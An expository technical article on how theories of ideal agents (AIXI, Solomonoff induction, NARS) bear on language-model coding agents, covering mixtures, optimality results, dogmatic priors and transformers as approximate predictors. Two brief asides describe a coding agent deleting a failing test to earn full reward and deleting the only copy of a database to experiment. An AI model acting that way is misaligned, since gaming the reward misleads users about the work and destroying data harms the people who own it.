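# Theoretical models of general intelligence applied to language-model agents

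## Language-model agents, ideal agents and what it means for a theory to apply

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop. The model issues a command, an ordinary program carries it out, and the program adds the result to the text that the model reads next. People use these agents to write software, search the web and analyse data.

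Theories of generally intelligent agents predate language-model agents. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an agent that learns and acts optimally across all computable worlds, assuming unlimited computation. Pei Wang built the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) on the opposite assumption, that a reasoner never has enough knowledge, time or memory. Neither Hutter nor Wang had language models in mind, and it is not obvious that either theory has any bearing on them, partly because "bearing on" can mean several things.

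### The parts of a language-model agent

The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness, which other writers call scaffolding, is the ordinary program around the model. It builds the prompt, calls the tools, keeps track of state and runs the loop.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes one such program, the scaffolding of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on permissions and the working directory, and the user's request. The tools include a shell for running commands, a tool for updating a plan, and web search. The scaffolding then queries the model. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffolding executes it, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again.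 The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. Each query resends the whole conversation, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one.

A model's context is the text it receives in one query, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the window. Codex therefore compacts the conversation once it passes a set threshold, replacing it with a shorter list of items that represents it. Agents can also keep notes or a memory store outside the context and fetch passages from them later.

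The model is trained in several stages, which Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey*. Developers pretrain the network on a large body of unlabelled text, adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts that text well. They then fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers, and after that use reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights towards outputs that score higher. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two versions of this last stage. In preference training, an episode consists of one prompt and one scored response. In agentic reinforcement learning, an episode runs over many steps, the model observes only part of the state of the world, and it can be rewarded for completing the task or for progress along the way.

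Once training ends, a language-model agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works. The agent then adapts through in-context learning: examples, error messages and earlier attempts in the context change what the model does next, but, as Plaat and colleagues note, no parameters change. The agent therefore learns slowly in its weights and quickly in its context, and a theory that fits one kind of learning may not fit the other.

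### A coding agent in the formal vocabulary

For example, a user might ask a coding agent to fix the one failing test in a small software library. The test checks a function that reads dates. The agent runs the tests, reads the error, opens the source file, edits four lines, runs the tests again, sees them pass and reports back. The terms of agent theory fit this episode as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the coding agent |
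|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent does at one step | A tool call, such as running the tests or replacing four lines; at the end, the closing message |
| Percept | What the agent receives at one step | The output of the call: an error trace, the contents of a file, a line reporting that all tests passed |
| History | All actions and percepts so far | The user's request and every call and output since |
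| Policy | A rule that gives the probability of each action after each history | The model together with its scaffolding |
| Environment | A rule that gives the probability of each percept after each history and action | The repository, the shell, the test runner and the user, so far as they determine what comes back |
| Reward | A number that scores the outcome | In training, 1 if all tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise |

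Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, writes the policy as π(a | h) and the environment as μ(e | h, a), where h is the history, a the action and e the percept. The probability of a whole episode is the product of these terms, step by step:

P(episode) = π(a₁) · μ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁, a₂) · …

Three of the rows in the table depend on a choice that the table doesn't show. Where one action ends is a matter of convention. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which describes a system for training agents, counts everything the model generates in one call as a single action. One could instead count each token, or word fragment, as an action. Counting whole calls suits the coding agent better, because percepts arrive only between calls.

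The concept of a policy fits language-model agents less well. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent's policy on the full interaction history, as agent theory usually does. After compaction, the model no longer has that full history in its context. The definition still applies formally, because a policy can ignore most of its input. But a result about agents that make the best use of everything they have observed will not cover an agent that has discarded much of it.

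Then there is reward. AIXI receives a reward as part of every percept, and goes on receiving it for as long as it runs. The coding agent at work gets a line of text reporting that the tests passed, and nothing in the loop that Bolin describes delivers a number. Reward did its work earlier, when it shaped the weights. (It is also a crude score. An agent that deletes the failing test earns the same 1.)

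### Predicting with a mixture

AIXI is built on a method of prediction called a Bayesian mixture, which is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the coding agent has not changed the code yet and is about to run the failing test. Either the code has a real bug and the test fails on every run, or the test is flaky, perhaps because it depends on the system clock, and fails half the time. Let the prior probabilities of these two hypotheses be 3/4 for the bug and 1/4 for flakiness. The mixture predicts by averaging the hypotheses' predictions according to their current weights. After each percept, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the percept, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

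| Runs so far | Weight of "bug" | Weight of "flaky" | Predicted chance that the next run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| One failure | 6/7 | 1/7 | 13/14 |
| Two failures | 12/13 | 1/13 | 25/26 |
| Two failures, then a pass | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The mixture put almost all its probability on the bug, and that hypothesis was wrong. The usual measure of such an error is log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened, counted in bits. The mixture gave the three outcomes probabilities of 7/8, 13/14 and 1/26, which multiply to 1/32, a loss of 5 bits. Someone who knew from the start that the test was flaky would have given the three outcomes a joint probability of 1/8, a loss of 3 bits. The 2-bit gap will never grow, however often the agent reruns the test, because the two make identical predictions from here on.

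That 2 is log₂(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, here 1/4. The same formula gives the ceiling for any mixture. The probability a mixture gives to a sequence is a sum that includes the true hypothesis's probability times w, so the mixture can never fall more than log₂(1/w) bits behind the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis had no prior weight, there would be no ceiling.

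Suwandi gives the version for agents, in which the hypotheses are whole environments, and adds that the agent's own choice of action does not change their weights. When the agent reruns the test, only the output is evidence about the bug, not the decision to rerun it.

Nothing in the calculation justified the prior of 3/4. Ray Solomonoff proposed deriving priors from the length of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal computer. A log file with a million identical lines has a low K, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because the shortest program that produces it does little more than list the tosses. Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates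 between the two machines. The constant hardly matters for long objects, but for short ones it can be much larger than K itself.

Solomonoff induction predicts with a mixture of all computable hypotheses, weighted by the universal prior. This prior gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight of about 2 to the power minus K, so each extra bit of program halves the weight. A world that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a weight of about one in a million, but by the same calculation as in the flaky-test example, this adds only about 20 bits to the predictor's total loss over its lifetime. No algorithm can compute K in general or run the full mixture.

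### Two ideal agents with opposite premises

AIXI turns Solomonoff induction into an agent. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments, with each weighted by the universal prior and by how well it has predicted the history so far. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. If rerunning an unchanged test would reveal whether it is flaky, and knowing that would raise later reward, then the rerun already has a high expected reward. They use "optimal" to mean that AIXI earns the most reward on average over all these environments under the universal prior, though not in every one. No physical machine can perform the computation this requires.

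NARS is a reasoning system designed to work when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system under this assumption is finite, must work in real time, and has to stay open to tasks and evidence that nobody foresaw. Most programs also have limited resources, but Wang argues in the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* that those resources are sufficient for the goals the programs attempt, and that they attempt no others. In NARS's logic, every belief carries a measure of its evidence.

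Shane Legg and Hutter argued that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is either superfluous or wrong. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they said, would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. Wang replies in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that an idealisation can remove what it was meant to explain, and that a system designed for limited resources need not approach the unlimited ideal as its resources grow. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. This is compatible with Wang's claim, because the existence of such algorithms does not show that any particular system approaches AIXI as its resources grow. That would still have to be shown for language-model agents.

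### Four senses of "apply"

A theory may apply to an agent as a bound, a limit that no agent can exceed. AIXI sets such a bound for every agent, including the coding agent, because by definition no agent scores higher on reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior. But Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised algorithm may well beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, so the bound does not limit how well an agent can repair date functions. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm. Its proper counterpart is an architecture together with its training procedure, and anyone who wants to compare it with a trained model should first give AIXI the same training data.

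A theory may apply as a description of how the agent in fact behaves, which can be tested empirically. For example, one could show the coding agent two failures and a pass, and check whether its next prediction moves as the mixture's does. A theory of how a system ought to reason can also describe a system that nobody built to follow it. *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition* uses NARS to reinterpret well-known results about human judgement, including the Linda problem, in which people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". Its argument is that human minds evolved under the same shortage that NARS assumes. This is a reason to expect a match in people, but a match in language-model agents would need separate evidence.

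A theorem from the theory may also apply to the agent, but only if the agent satisfies the theorem's assumptions; resembling the theory's ideal agent is not enough. Suwandi proves guarantees for any learned predictor, whatever its architecture, whose log loss on its training distribution stays within a stated margin of the ideal mixture's and whose training covered the situations it will meet in use. Neither a low measured loss on a data set nor good prediction of unrelated text establishes that a model is within that margin. The arguments so far for viewing language models as approximate Solomonoff predictors do not establish it for any deployed model either. The guarantees also concern the prediction of percepts, such as what a test runner will print, whereas a coding agent mostly generates actions. One network may do both, but accuracy at one does not carry over to the other.

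Lastly, a theory may serve as a design. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues for using existing theories this way. Under AIXI's template, a designer trains a very general predictor and then adds explicit planning on top. Van Duijn and colleagues show that a single language model can fill every role in such a design, choosing the action under one prompt and predicting or scoring the next state under others. Genewein and colleagues leave open how closely current scaffolding follows AIXI's template. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, from which one cannot derive the design of a combustion engine.

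Success in one of these senses guarantees little in the others. Suppose an engineer gives the coding agent AIXI's layout, with a network that predicts what each command will return and a search for the sequence of commands with the highest predicted reward. AIXI has been useful as a design, but the agent has none of its guarantees. The search will favour commands whose results the network overestimates, and those tend to be commands that were rare in training, which is where Suwandi locates the danger. Conversely, a pretrained network could satisfy a theorem about mixture prediction even if its developers had never heard of Solomonoff.

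The coding agent's situation is close to the one Wang describes in his work on NARS, because its context window is finite, its user can interrupt with a new request at any moment, and the next error message may contradict the last. In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), Wang argues that a theory for this situation has to start from the shortage of knowledge and resources, and that minor revisions of traditional models will not produce one. Even if Wang is right, this settles only what kind of theory the agent's situation calls for, not whether a network trained to predict text handles the shortage in anything like the way NARS does.

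## What AIXI is proved to do, and under which assumptions

AIXI's definition fits on one line. As before, a stands for an action and e for a percept, and every percept includes a reward r. For an agent that has reached step k of a life of m steps, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the next action, here in slightly adapted notation, as

aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[eₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ[q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ] 2^(−ℓ(q))

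The square brackets hold whatever each max or Σ ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

Each q is a program that could be the entire environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The universal computer U runs q on the agent's actions and prints percepts. The last sum includes every program that prints exactly these percepts in response to exactly these actions, and weights each one by 2^(−ℓ(q)). AIXI learns only by removing programs from the sum when they contradict the history. All these programs are deterministic, unlike the flaky-test hypothesis earlier, but this does not exclude noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, each with its own list of coin tosses.

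The term (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from the present step to the last. Sums and maxima alternate to its left, back to the present step. Each Σ averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each max picks the best action given the percepts received by then. The "arg" at the front means that the formula returns the best action rather than its value.

A small case shows why the alternation matters. Suppose the coding agent has two steps left, and only two programs still fit its history. In the 3-bit program, the date function has a bug. In the 4-bit program, the clock setting is wrong. (Real programs would be far longer.) At each step, the agent can edit the code, edit the setting, or read a log that shows which one is at fault. It earns 1 if the test passes at the end, and a wrong edit can't be undone. Editing the code immediately succeeds only if the date function has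 the bug, so its value is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/16) = 2/3. Reading the log and then making the right edit succeeds in both cases, so its value is 1. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would gain nothing from the log, because its second action could not depend on what the log contained.

### Prediction has a fixed budget of errors

The strongest theorem behind AIXI concerns prediction alone. Suppose that a rule μ generates a sequence of bits, possibly at random, and that some program computes μ's probabilities. Write ξ for the universal mixture, and let μₜ and ξₜ be the probabilities that the two give to the next bit being 0. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states Solomonoff's result as

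Σ[t] E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant

The sum on the left runs over all time, and E is the average over the sequences that μ might generate. If μ takes 20 bits to specify, the total squared error is at most about 7 plus the constant. An infinite sum is finite only if its terms approach zero, so the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

For a sequence without randomness, the bound derived earlier limits a mixture's total log loss to K bits. Each time the mixture gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, its loss grows by at least one bit. It can therefore make this mistake at most K times, or twenty times if K is 20, however long the sequence runs.

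Hutter extends the bound to decisions, as long as they don't influence the sequence. Suppose each wrong decision incurs a loss of at most 1, and let L be the expected total loss for someone who knows μ. Using the mixture instead adds at most 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L · ln 2 · K(μ)) to L. If K(μ) is 20 and L is 10,000, this bound is about 770, less than 8% of L, and the percentage falls as L grows. Hutter concludes that, computing time aside, sequence prediction has been "solved in a universal way".

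AIXI's forecasts of its own percepts also converge to the truth. The proof hardly changes, because the actions enter it only as what Hutter calls "pure spectators". But the result covers only the actions that AIXI actually takes.

### Acting well is harder to guarantee

After each prediction, a predictor learns what the right answer was, whereas an agent learns only what its chosen action did. Hutter illustrates the difference with an example that can be adapted to the coding agent. Suppose a service accepts a single 20-bit access code and returns the same error for every other code. This environment takes about 20 bits to specify, so a predictor would make only about twenty mistakes, but an agent that has to find the code may need more than a million attempts. No method avoids this without prior information about the code, so no useful limit on an agent's errors can depend on K alone.

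In Hutter's other example, the first action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0 at every later step. Two such environments differ only in which action leads to which reward, so every policy fails completely in one of them. Therefore, no policy, including AIXI's, can be guaranteed to eventually do as well as an informed agent in all computable environments.

What remains is a set of weaker results. AIXI is Bayes-optimal, the property described earlier: by definition, no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this expected reward into a measure of intelligence. In a form close to the one that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use, the intelligence of a policy π is

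Υ(π) = Σ[ν] 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where ν ranges over environments and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is the policy's expected reward in the mixture, so "AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter intelligence" and "AIXI is Bayes-optimal" are the same statement. It carries weight only for someone who accepts the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does not, and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor (the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits) on which Legg and Hutter rest them.

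AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved this for mixtures over any set of environments. The lack of conditions is a reason to suspect that the result is weak, and it turns out to be.

In the same paper, Hutter proves a more substantial result about self-optimising policies. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward converges to the best achievable in every environment in the class. The two-worlds example shows that some classes have no such policy. But if a class has one, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimising. Classes that have one include repeated games, classification tasks and ergodic Markov decision processes.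 An ergodic Markov decision process is, roughly, an environment with a visible state in which no mistake is permanent. A coding agent whose repository can be restored after every mistake is closer to meeting this condition than one with write access to a live customer database.

The mixture in this theorem covers only the class in question, but AIXI mixes over all computable environments, a class that has no self-optimising policy. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to AIXI, even in an environment where AIXI could recover from its mistakes.

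### What the theorems take for granted

These results assume a computable environment, one whose percept probabilities some program can calculate or at least approximate. They also assume that the agent is separate from the environment. Hutter models the two as machines with private working memory, connected only by a channel for actions and a channel for percepts. In this model, nothing that happens in the environment can alter the agent's program, so agents that are part of their environment need a different theory.

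Each percept includes a bounded numerical reward, which AIXI accepts as given. Hutter expected people to supply this reward, as the part of the environment that decides what counts as good. The agent keeps its entire history. The designer chooses the universal computer U and either a lifetime for the agent or a scheme for discounting later rewards.

The last assumption is unlimited computation. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reconstructs an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable predictor, however much computation it uses, can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence it never learns by calculating its probabilities for the next bit at each step and outputting a bit to which it gives one half or less. The sequence is computable because this procedure computes it.

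A language model is a computable predictor, so the argument covers it. A program that contains a copy of the model, and always answers "yes" or "no", whichever the model assigns the lower probability, produces a sequence that the model will never learn to predict. A test runner doesn't behave like this, but an opponent with a copy of the model could.

The universal mixture escapes Putnam's argument only because it is not computable. It is what logicians call limit-computable. A program can print a series of estimates that eventually approach the right value, but no step in the series tells anyone how close the current estimate is, and the next one may be worse. Hutter places AIXI's choice of action in the same category. If someone sets a rule for when to stop and use the current estimate, Sterkenburg points out, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and the guarantee of learning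 every computable sequence is gone. (Hutter also devised a time-bounded version of AIXI, which has its own guarantee.)

### Priors that make AIXI follow any policy

In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of universal computer can determine everything AIXI does. Hutter's 2003 exposition had called AIXI "parameter-free" and said that it depended only slightly on this choice.

The argument starts from the fact that a universal prior only has to give every computable environment some weight, however small. One can therefore shrink all the weights in any universal mixture and give the freed weight to a single chosen environment. The result is still a universal mixture, and some universal computer corresponds to it.

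Now pick any computable policy π. For the coding agent, let π be to rerun the failing test for ever and never edit anything. Build an environment ν that returns just what the ordinary mixture ξ would return for as long as the agent follows π. From the first departure onwards, ν returns a reward of 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter combine the two into a new mixture, which they call the dogmatic prior:

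ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Here ε is a small positive number, say 0.01, so ν starts with 100 times the weight of ξ. Suppose rerunning the test has an expected reward of 0.02 under ξ, because the test is flaky and sometimes passes. The environments ν and ξ agree on the policy π, so rerunning also has an expected reward of 0.02 under ξ′. Editing the code has an expected reward of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Since ξ has 1/101 of the weight, editing has an expected reward of less than 0.01 under ξ′, so AIXI reruns the test.

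The agent reruns the test at the next step too. The output was equally probable under ν and ξ, so the ratio of their weights is still 100 to 1. Only an edit could produce evidence against ν, but ν makes an edit look worthless. The agent will depart from π only if its expected reward from rerunning falls to about 0.01 or below. Otherwise it never learns whether the four-line fix works, even in a world where the fix would have earned the full reward every time.

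AIXI's incentive to explore depends on a sensible prior. Under a dogmatic prior, the expected reward of every experiment is close to zero, so AIXI never experiments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to several interacting agents, still names this prior as a notable case in which AIXI fails to converge to optimal action.

Leike and Hutter apply the construction to simple tasks. When AIXI is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly, it can get stuck on a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. This problem disappears if AIXI looks only one step ahead, because it then gives no weight to losing all later reward. When choosing among slot machines, AIXI can stay forever with any machine that pays something.

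They also describe a case that requires the agent to have a finite lifetime of m steps. They build a universal computer whose programs all begin with m arbitrary bits that scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Averaged over all possible scramblings, every action has the same consequences, so all policies tie and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

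It follows that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter intelligence measure, Υ, when the measure uses an ordinary prior. Choosing the measure's prior instead can bring any computable policy, including one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum score. A claim that one agent has a higher Υ than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the universal computer that defines the measure's prior.

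AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever computer is used, but so is every other policy. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from any of them. Any two different policies choose different actions at some point in some history. Some computable environment plays out that history, then gives reward 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after any other. The second policy does worse there, so it doesn't match or beat the first in every environment. This works for any pair, so every policy is Pareto optimal, including the one that only reruns the test.

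Leike and Hutter found only one optimality criterion that is nontrivial, achievable and independent of the choice of universal computer. It requires that an agent's average shortfall from the best achievable reward go to zero in every computable environment. AIXI doesn't meet it. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore built by adding bursts of deliberate exploration, does, but Leike and Hutter consider the exploration excessive because the agent must try actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous. The criterion also measures the shortfall from the best reward achievable in the agent's current situation, so a coding agent that deletes the only copy of a database to see what happens has no shortfall afterwards if it has no way to restore the data.

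### Why changing the computer spares prediction and not action

Theorists have mostly not worried about the choice of universal computer, because it changes K by at most a constant. This result is the invariance theorem. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives its form for mixtures: for any two universal computers U and V there are positive constants c and C such that

c · M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C · M_U(x) for every sequence x

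where M_U(x) is the probability that the mixture based on U gives to x. Taking logarithms, the total log loss of one mixture never differs from that of the other by more than a fixed number of bits.

The dogmatic prior easily satisfies this theorem. With ε at 0.01, it gives the ordinary mixture a weight of 1/200, so its total log loss can never exceed the ordinary mixture's by more than 7.6 bits. While the agent keeps rerunning the test, the excess is below one bit. An agent can therefore predict almost perfectly for its whole life and still act arbitrarily badly, because log loss measures only errors about percepts that arrive, while the choice of action also depends on forecasts for actions the agent doesn't take.

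Even for prediction, the theorem guarantees less than it seems to. Sterkenburg stresses that the order of the choices matters. If two computers are fixed first, the constant becomes less important as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, one can find two computers whose probabilities for it differ by any factor. The second case applies to a coding session of a few hundred tool calls, which is one particular, short sequence.

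Attempts to single out a natural computer have not succeeded. Markus Müller tried to derive a weighting of computers from the lengths of the programs they need to simulate each other, and found that no such weighting exists. Requiring that the computer and some standard machine be easy to simulate on each other would still leave someone to choose the standard machine. This requirement also would not exclude much, since by Leike and Hutter's figures, simulating the ordinary computer on the dogmatic one takes only 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. Averaging over all universal computers doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) does this and proves that the result belongs to the same class of priors as before.

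### A prior made from human text

A language model's expectations at the start of a task come from its training text, its architecture and the training procedure, not from anyone's choice of a universal computer. Whether this eliminates the problem of bad priors is disputed.

Genewein and colleagues grant that the choice of computer can matter in practice. As a possible remedy, they propose gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. This is attractive because human text contains plenty of evidence about the alternatives to any one narrow policy. In the case of the failing test, an agent that only reruns tests will never learn what edits do, but the corpus contains the records of millions of programmers who edited their code and saw their tests pass.

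Sterkenburg argues that talk of universality only hides the choice of assumptions. For any computable prediction method, one can construct a universal computer for which that method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Describing a language model as an approximation of the universal predictor therefore does not identify its assumptions. Sterkenburg discusses experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks with randomly drawn weights tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly. This finding establishes one particular bias, but it does not link the networks to a universal prior, because every predictor favours whatever has a short description in some code.

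Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that Sven Neth posed for defenders of Solomonoff induction. They respond to worries about incomputability by pointing to computable approximations, and to worries about the choice of prior by pointing out that different priors converge in the long run. But computable approximations need not converge, so defenders can't rely on both answers at once.

The formal results favour Sterkenburg on one point, that data alone can't repair a dogmatic universal prior. Suppose AIXI starts with the dogmatic prior and first receives an entire library as percepts while following π. The environments ν and ξ assign the library the same probability, so the ratio of their weights is still 100 to 1 afterwards.

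This doesn't mean that language models have dogmatic priors. The environment ν is an artificial construction, and there is no reason to expect a network trained on many people's actions to single out its own departures from one policy. For common actions, such as editing a function and rerunning its test, the corpus very probably does determine what to expect, and Genewein and colleagues' remedy works. For actions that people rarely take or write about, such as using an undocumented option of an in-house tool, the corpus provides little evidence, and the forecast depends on how the network generalises. If the model wrongly predicts that such an option will fail, the agent will tend to avoid it and so collect no evidence to the contrary. This is a mild form of the dogmatic trap, and one can test for it by making an agent take actions it seldom chooses and comparing its forecasts with the results.

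### The results as questions about language-model agents

| Result | What it requires | What to ask of a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total prediction error has a limit set by K(μ) | A computable environment and the exact, incomputable mixture | How many bits does the model lose against the mixture, and on which histories? |
| Forecasts converge for the actions taken | In addition, the full history | What does the agent lose when its scaffolding compacts the context? |
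| Highest expected reward under the prior, which is also the highest Legg–Hutter score | Unlimited planning, a reward in every percept and a chosen universal computer | Does anything in the loop search for the action with the highest reward, and where does the reward come from? |
| Average reward converges to the best achievable | A class of environments in which some policy achieves this, and a mixture over that class | Can the agent recover from its mistakes where people use it? |
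| Changing the universal computer costs prediction a fixed number of bits, with no such limit for action | Two fixed computers and the exact mixtures | Are the model's forecasts accurate for actions it seldom takes? |
| Pareto optimality | Nothing, since every policy has it | Nothing |
| All of the above, as proved for AIXI | An agent outside its environment | Can the agent's actions change its own code, notes or reward? |

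## Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

If the model inside a coding agent came close to the universal mixture, the number of bits needed to specify a computable environment would limit the model's total prediction error in it. No language model can match the mixture exactly, because it is incomputable, but several researchers argue that ordinary training pushes a network towards it. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* and suggest that today's sequence models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far.

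### Log loss rewards Bayesian prediction

Suppose the training data are logs of 1,600 tests, each run three times. For 1,200 of the tests, the code has a real bug and the test fails every time. The other 400 tests are flaky and fail half the time. The logs don't record which tests are flaky. Training adjusts a network's weights to minimise its log loss on each result.

All 1,200 logs from buggy tests begin with two failures, as do about 100 of the logs from flaky tests. Of these 1,300 logs, 1,250 continue with a third failure. Predicting a third failure with probability 1,250/1,300, or 25/26, therefore minimizes log loss, and the Bayesian mixture gave the same probability in the flaky-test example. By matching the frequencies in the logs, the network makes the same predictions as the mixture without needing a list of hypotheses or an explicit rule for reweighting them.

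Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give the general form. Let w_ν be the share of training sequences that come from task ν, and let ξ = Σ w_ν · ν be the mixture with those weights. A predictor ρ then has an average loss of

H(ξ) + D(ξ ‖ ρ)

H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture ξ, a loss no predictor can avoid. D(ξ ‖ ρ) is the extra loss, in bits, from predicting with ρ instead of ξ. It is never negative and is zero only when ρ and ξ agree, so ξ is the only predictor that minimizes the total loss.

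Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start from the same identity but reject the conclusion. They point out that the identity does not involve program length. In the example, the bug hypothesis had a prior of 3/4 because three quarters of the tests had bugs. If only one quarter of them had contained bugs, the same training would have produced a prior of 1/4.

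### Updating without changing the weights

Computing a mixture over a great many tasks directly would be slow. A trained network can amortise the calculation: most of the computation happens during training, and the network then turns a context into a prediction in a single pass. Because its weights stay fixed after training, it has to infer anything about the current task from the context. This would explain in-context learning. A network can predict the third run well across all 1,600 tests only if it uses the first two runs to tell what kind of test it has been given.

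According to Genewein and colleagues, the network must be able to represent the mixture, and training must find the minimum. Both conditions can hold in controlled settings, where networks with frozen weights have matched exact Bayesian inference on non-trivial sources. The theory also implies that if a single task has positive weight in the training distribution, some prompt will concentrate the mixture on it, but no prompt can do this for a task with zero weight.

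Large language models fit the theory less well. Suppose a model has seen four runs of a test and estimates the chance that the tenth will fail. If the order of the runs carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's estimate must equal the average of the estimates it would give after seeing run five, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to run five's possible results. If a predictor breaks this rule, its own probabilities imply that its estimate will shift in a known direction on average, so it could have made that shift already. Falck and colleagues, whose work Genewein and colleagues discuss, found systematic violations of this rule in state-of-the-art language models.

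Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the loss, which practical models don't reach. That is fair, but it means that the theory alone says little about any deployed model until someone measures how far the model is from the minimum. (Li and Teng calculate what such a distance can cost.)

### Sampling programs at random

The mixture would be Solomonoff's only if each task occurred in training with a frequency of about 2^-K, where K is the task's Kolmogorov complexity. One can arrange this without computing K by choosing each bit of a program with a coin toss, running the program, and training on its output. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so shorter programs come up more often in the required proportion.

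In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs for a small universal machine, limited the programs' length and running time, and trained the networks to predict the outputs. The networks' skill transferred to sequences from other sources, such as context-free grammars, which can produce nested brackets, and Markov sources, in which the next symbol depends on the last few. According to Li and Teng, this approach would lead towards universal prediction if the limits on the programs were loosened as the network and its training data grew, provided that training kept finding good solutions.

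It is hard to tell how close those networks came to the ideal. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, note that sampling programs doesn't give the ideal prediction, so the original comparison used only a loose upper bound on the ideal's loss. Sampling also misses most long programs. A billion random programs have about one chance in a thousand of including any given 40-bit program, so the network has to extend what it learned from short programs to longer ones it never saw in training. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, conclude that the training data can't fully explain the networks' success on unseen inputs. A function that fits every training example can still give any output on other inputs, so the architecture and the training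 procedure must explain part of that success.

Commercial language models learn mainly from human text, in which frequencies reflect what people write. For example, a software licence notice appears at the top of millions of files even though it takes thousands of bits to specify on a bare machine, while a three-line recurrence with no known use may never appear. Broadening such a corpus gives more tasks a positive weight w, which limits the mixture's extra loss on each to log₂(1/w) bits, but it doesn't make the weights follow program length. The claim that a broad enough distribution approaches the universal prior is plausible for Grau-Moya and colleagues' random programs, but it is an additional hypothesis for human text.

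### Claims about models trained on text

Young and Witbrock's *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) proposes a bounded form of Solomonoff induction as a model of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. This is a hypothesis, and no theorem bounds how far a trained transformer is from the universal mixture.

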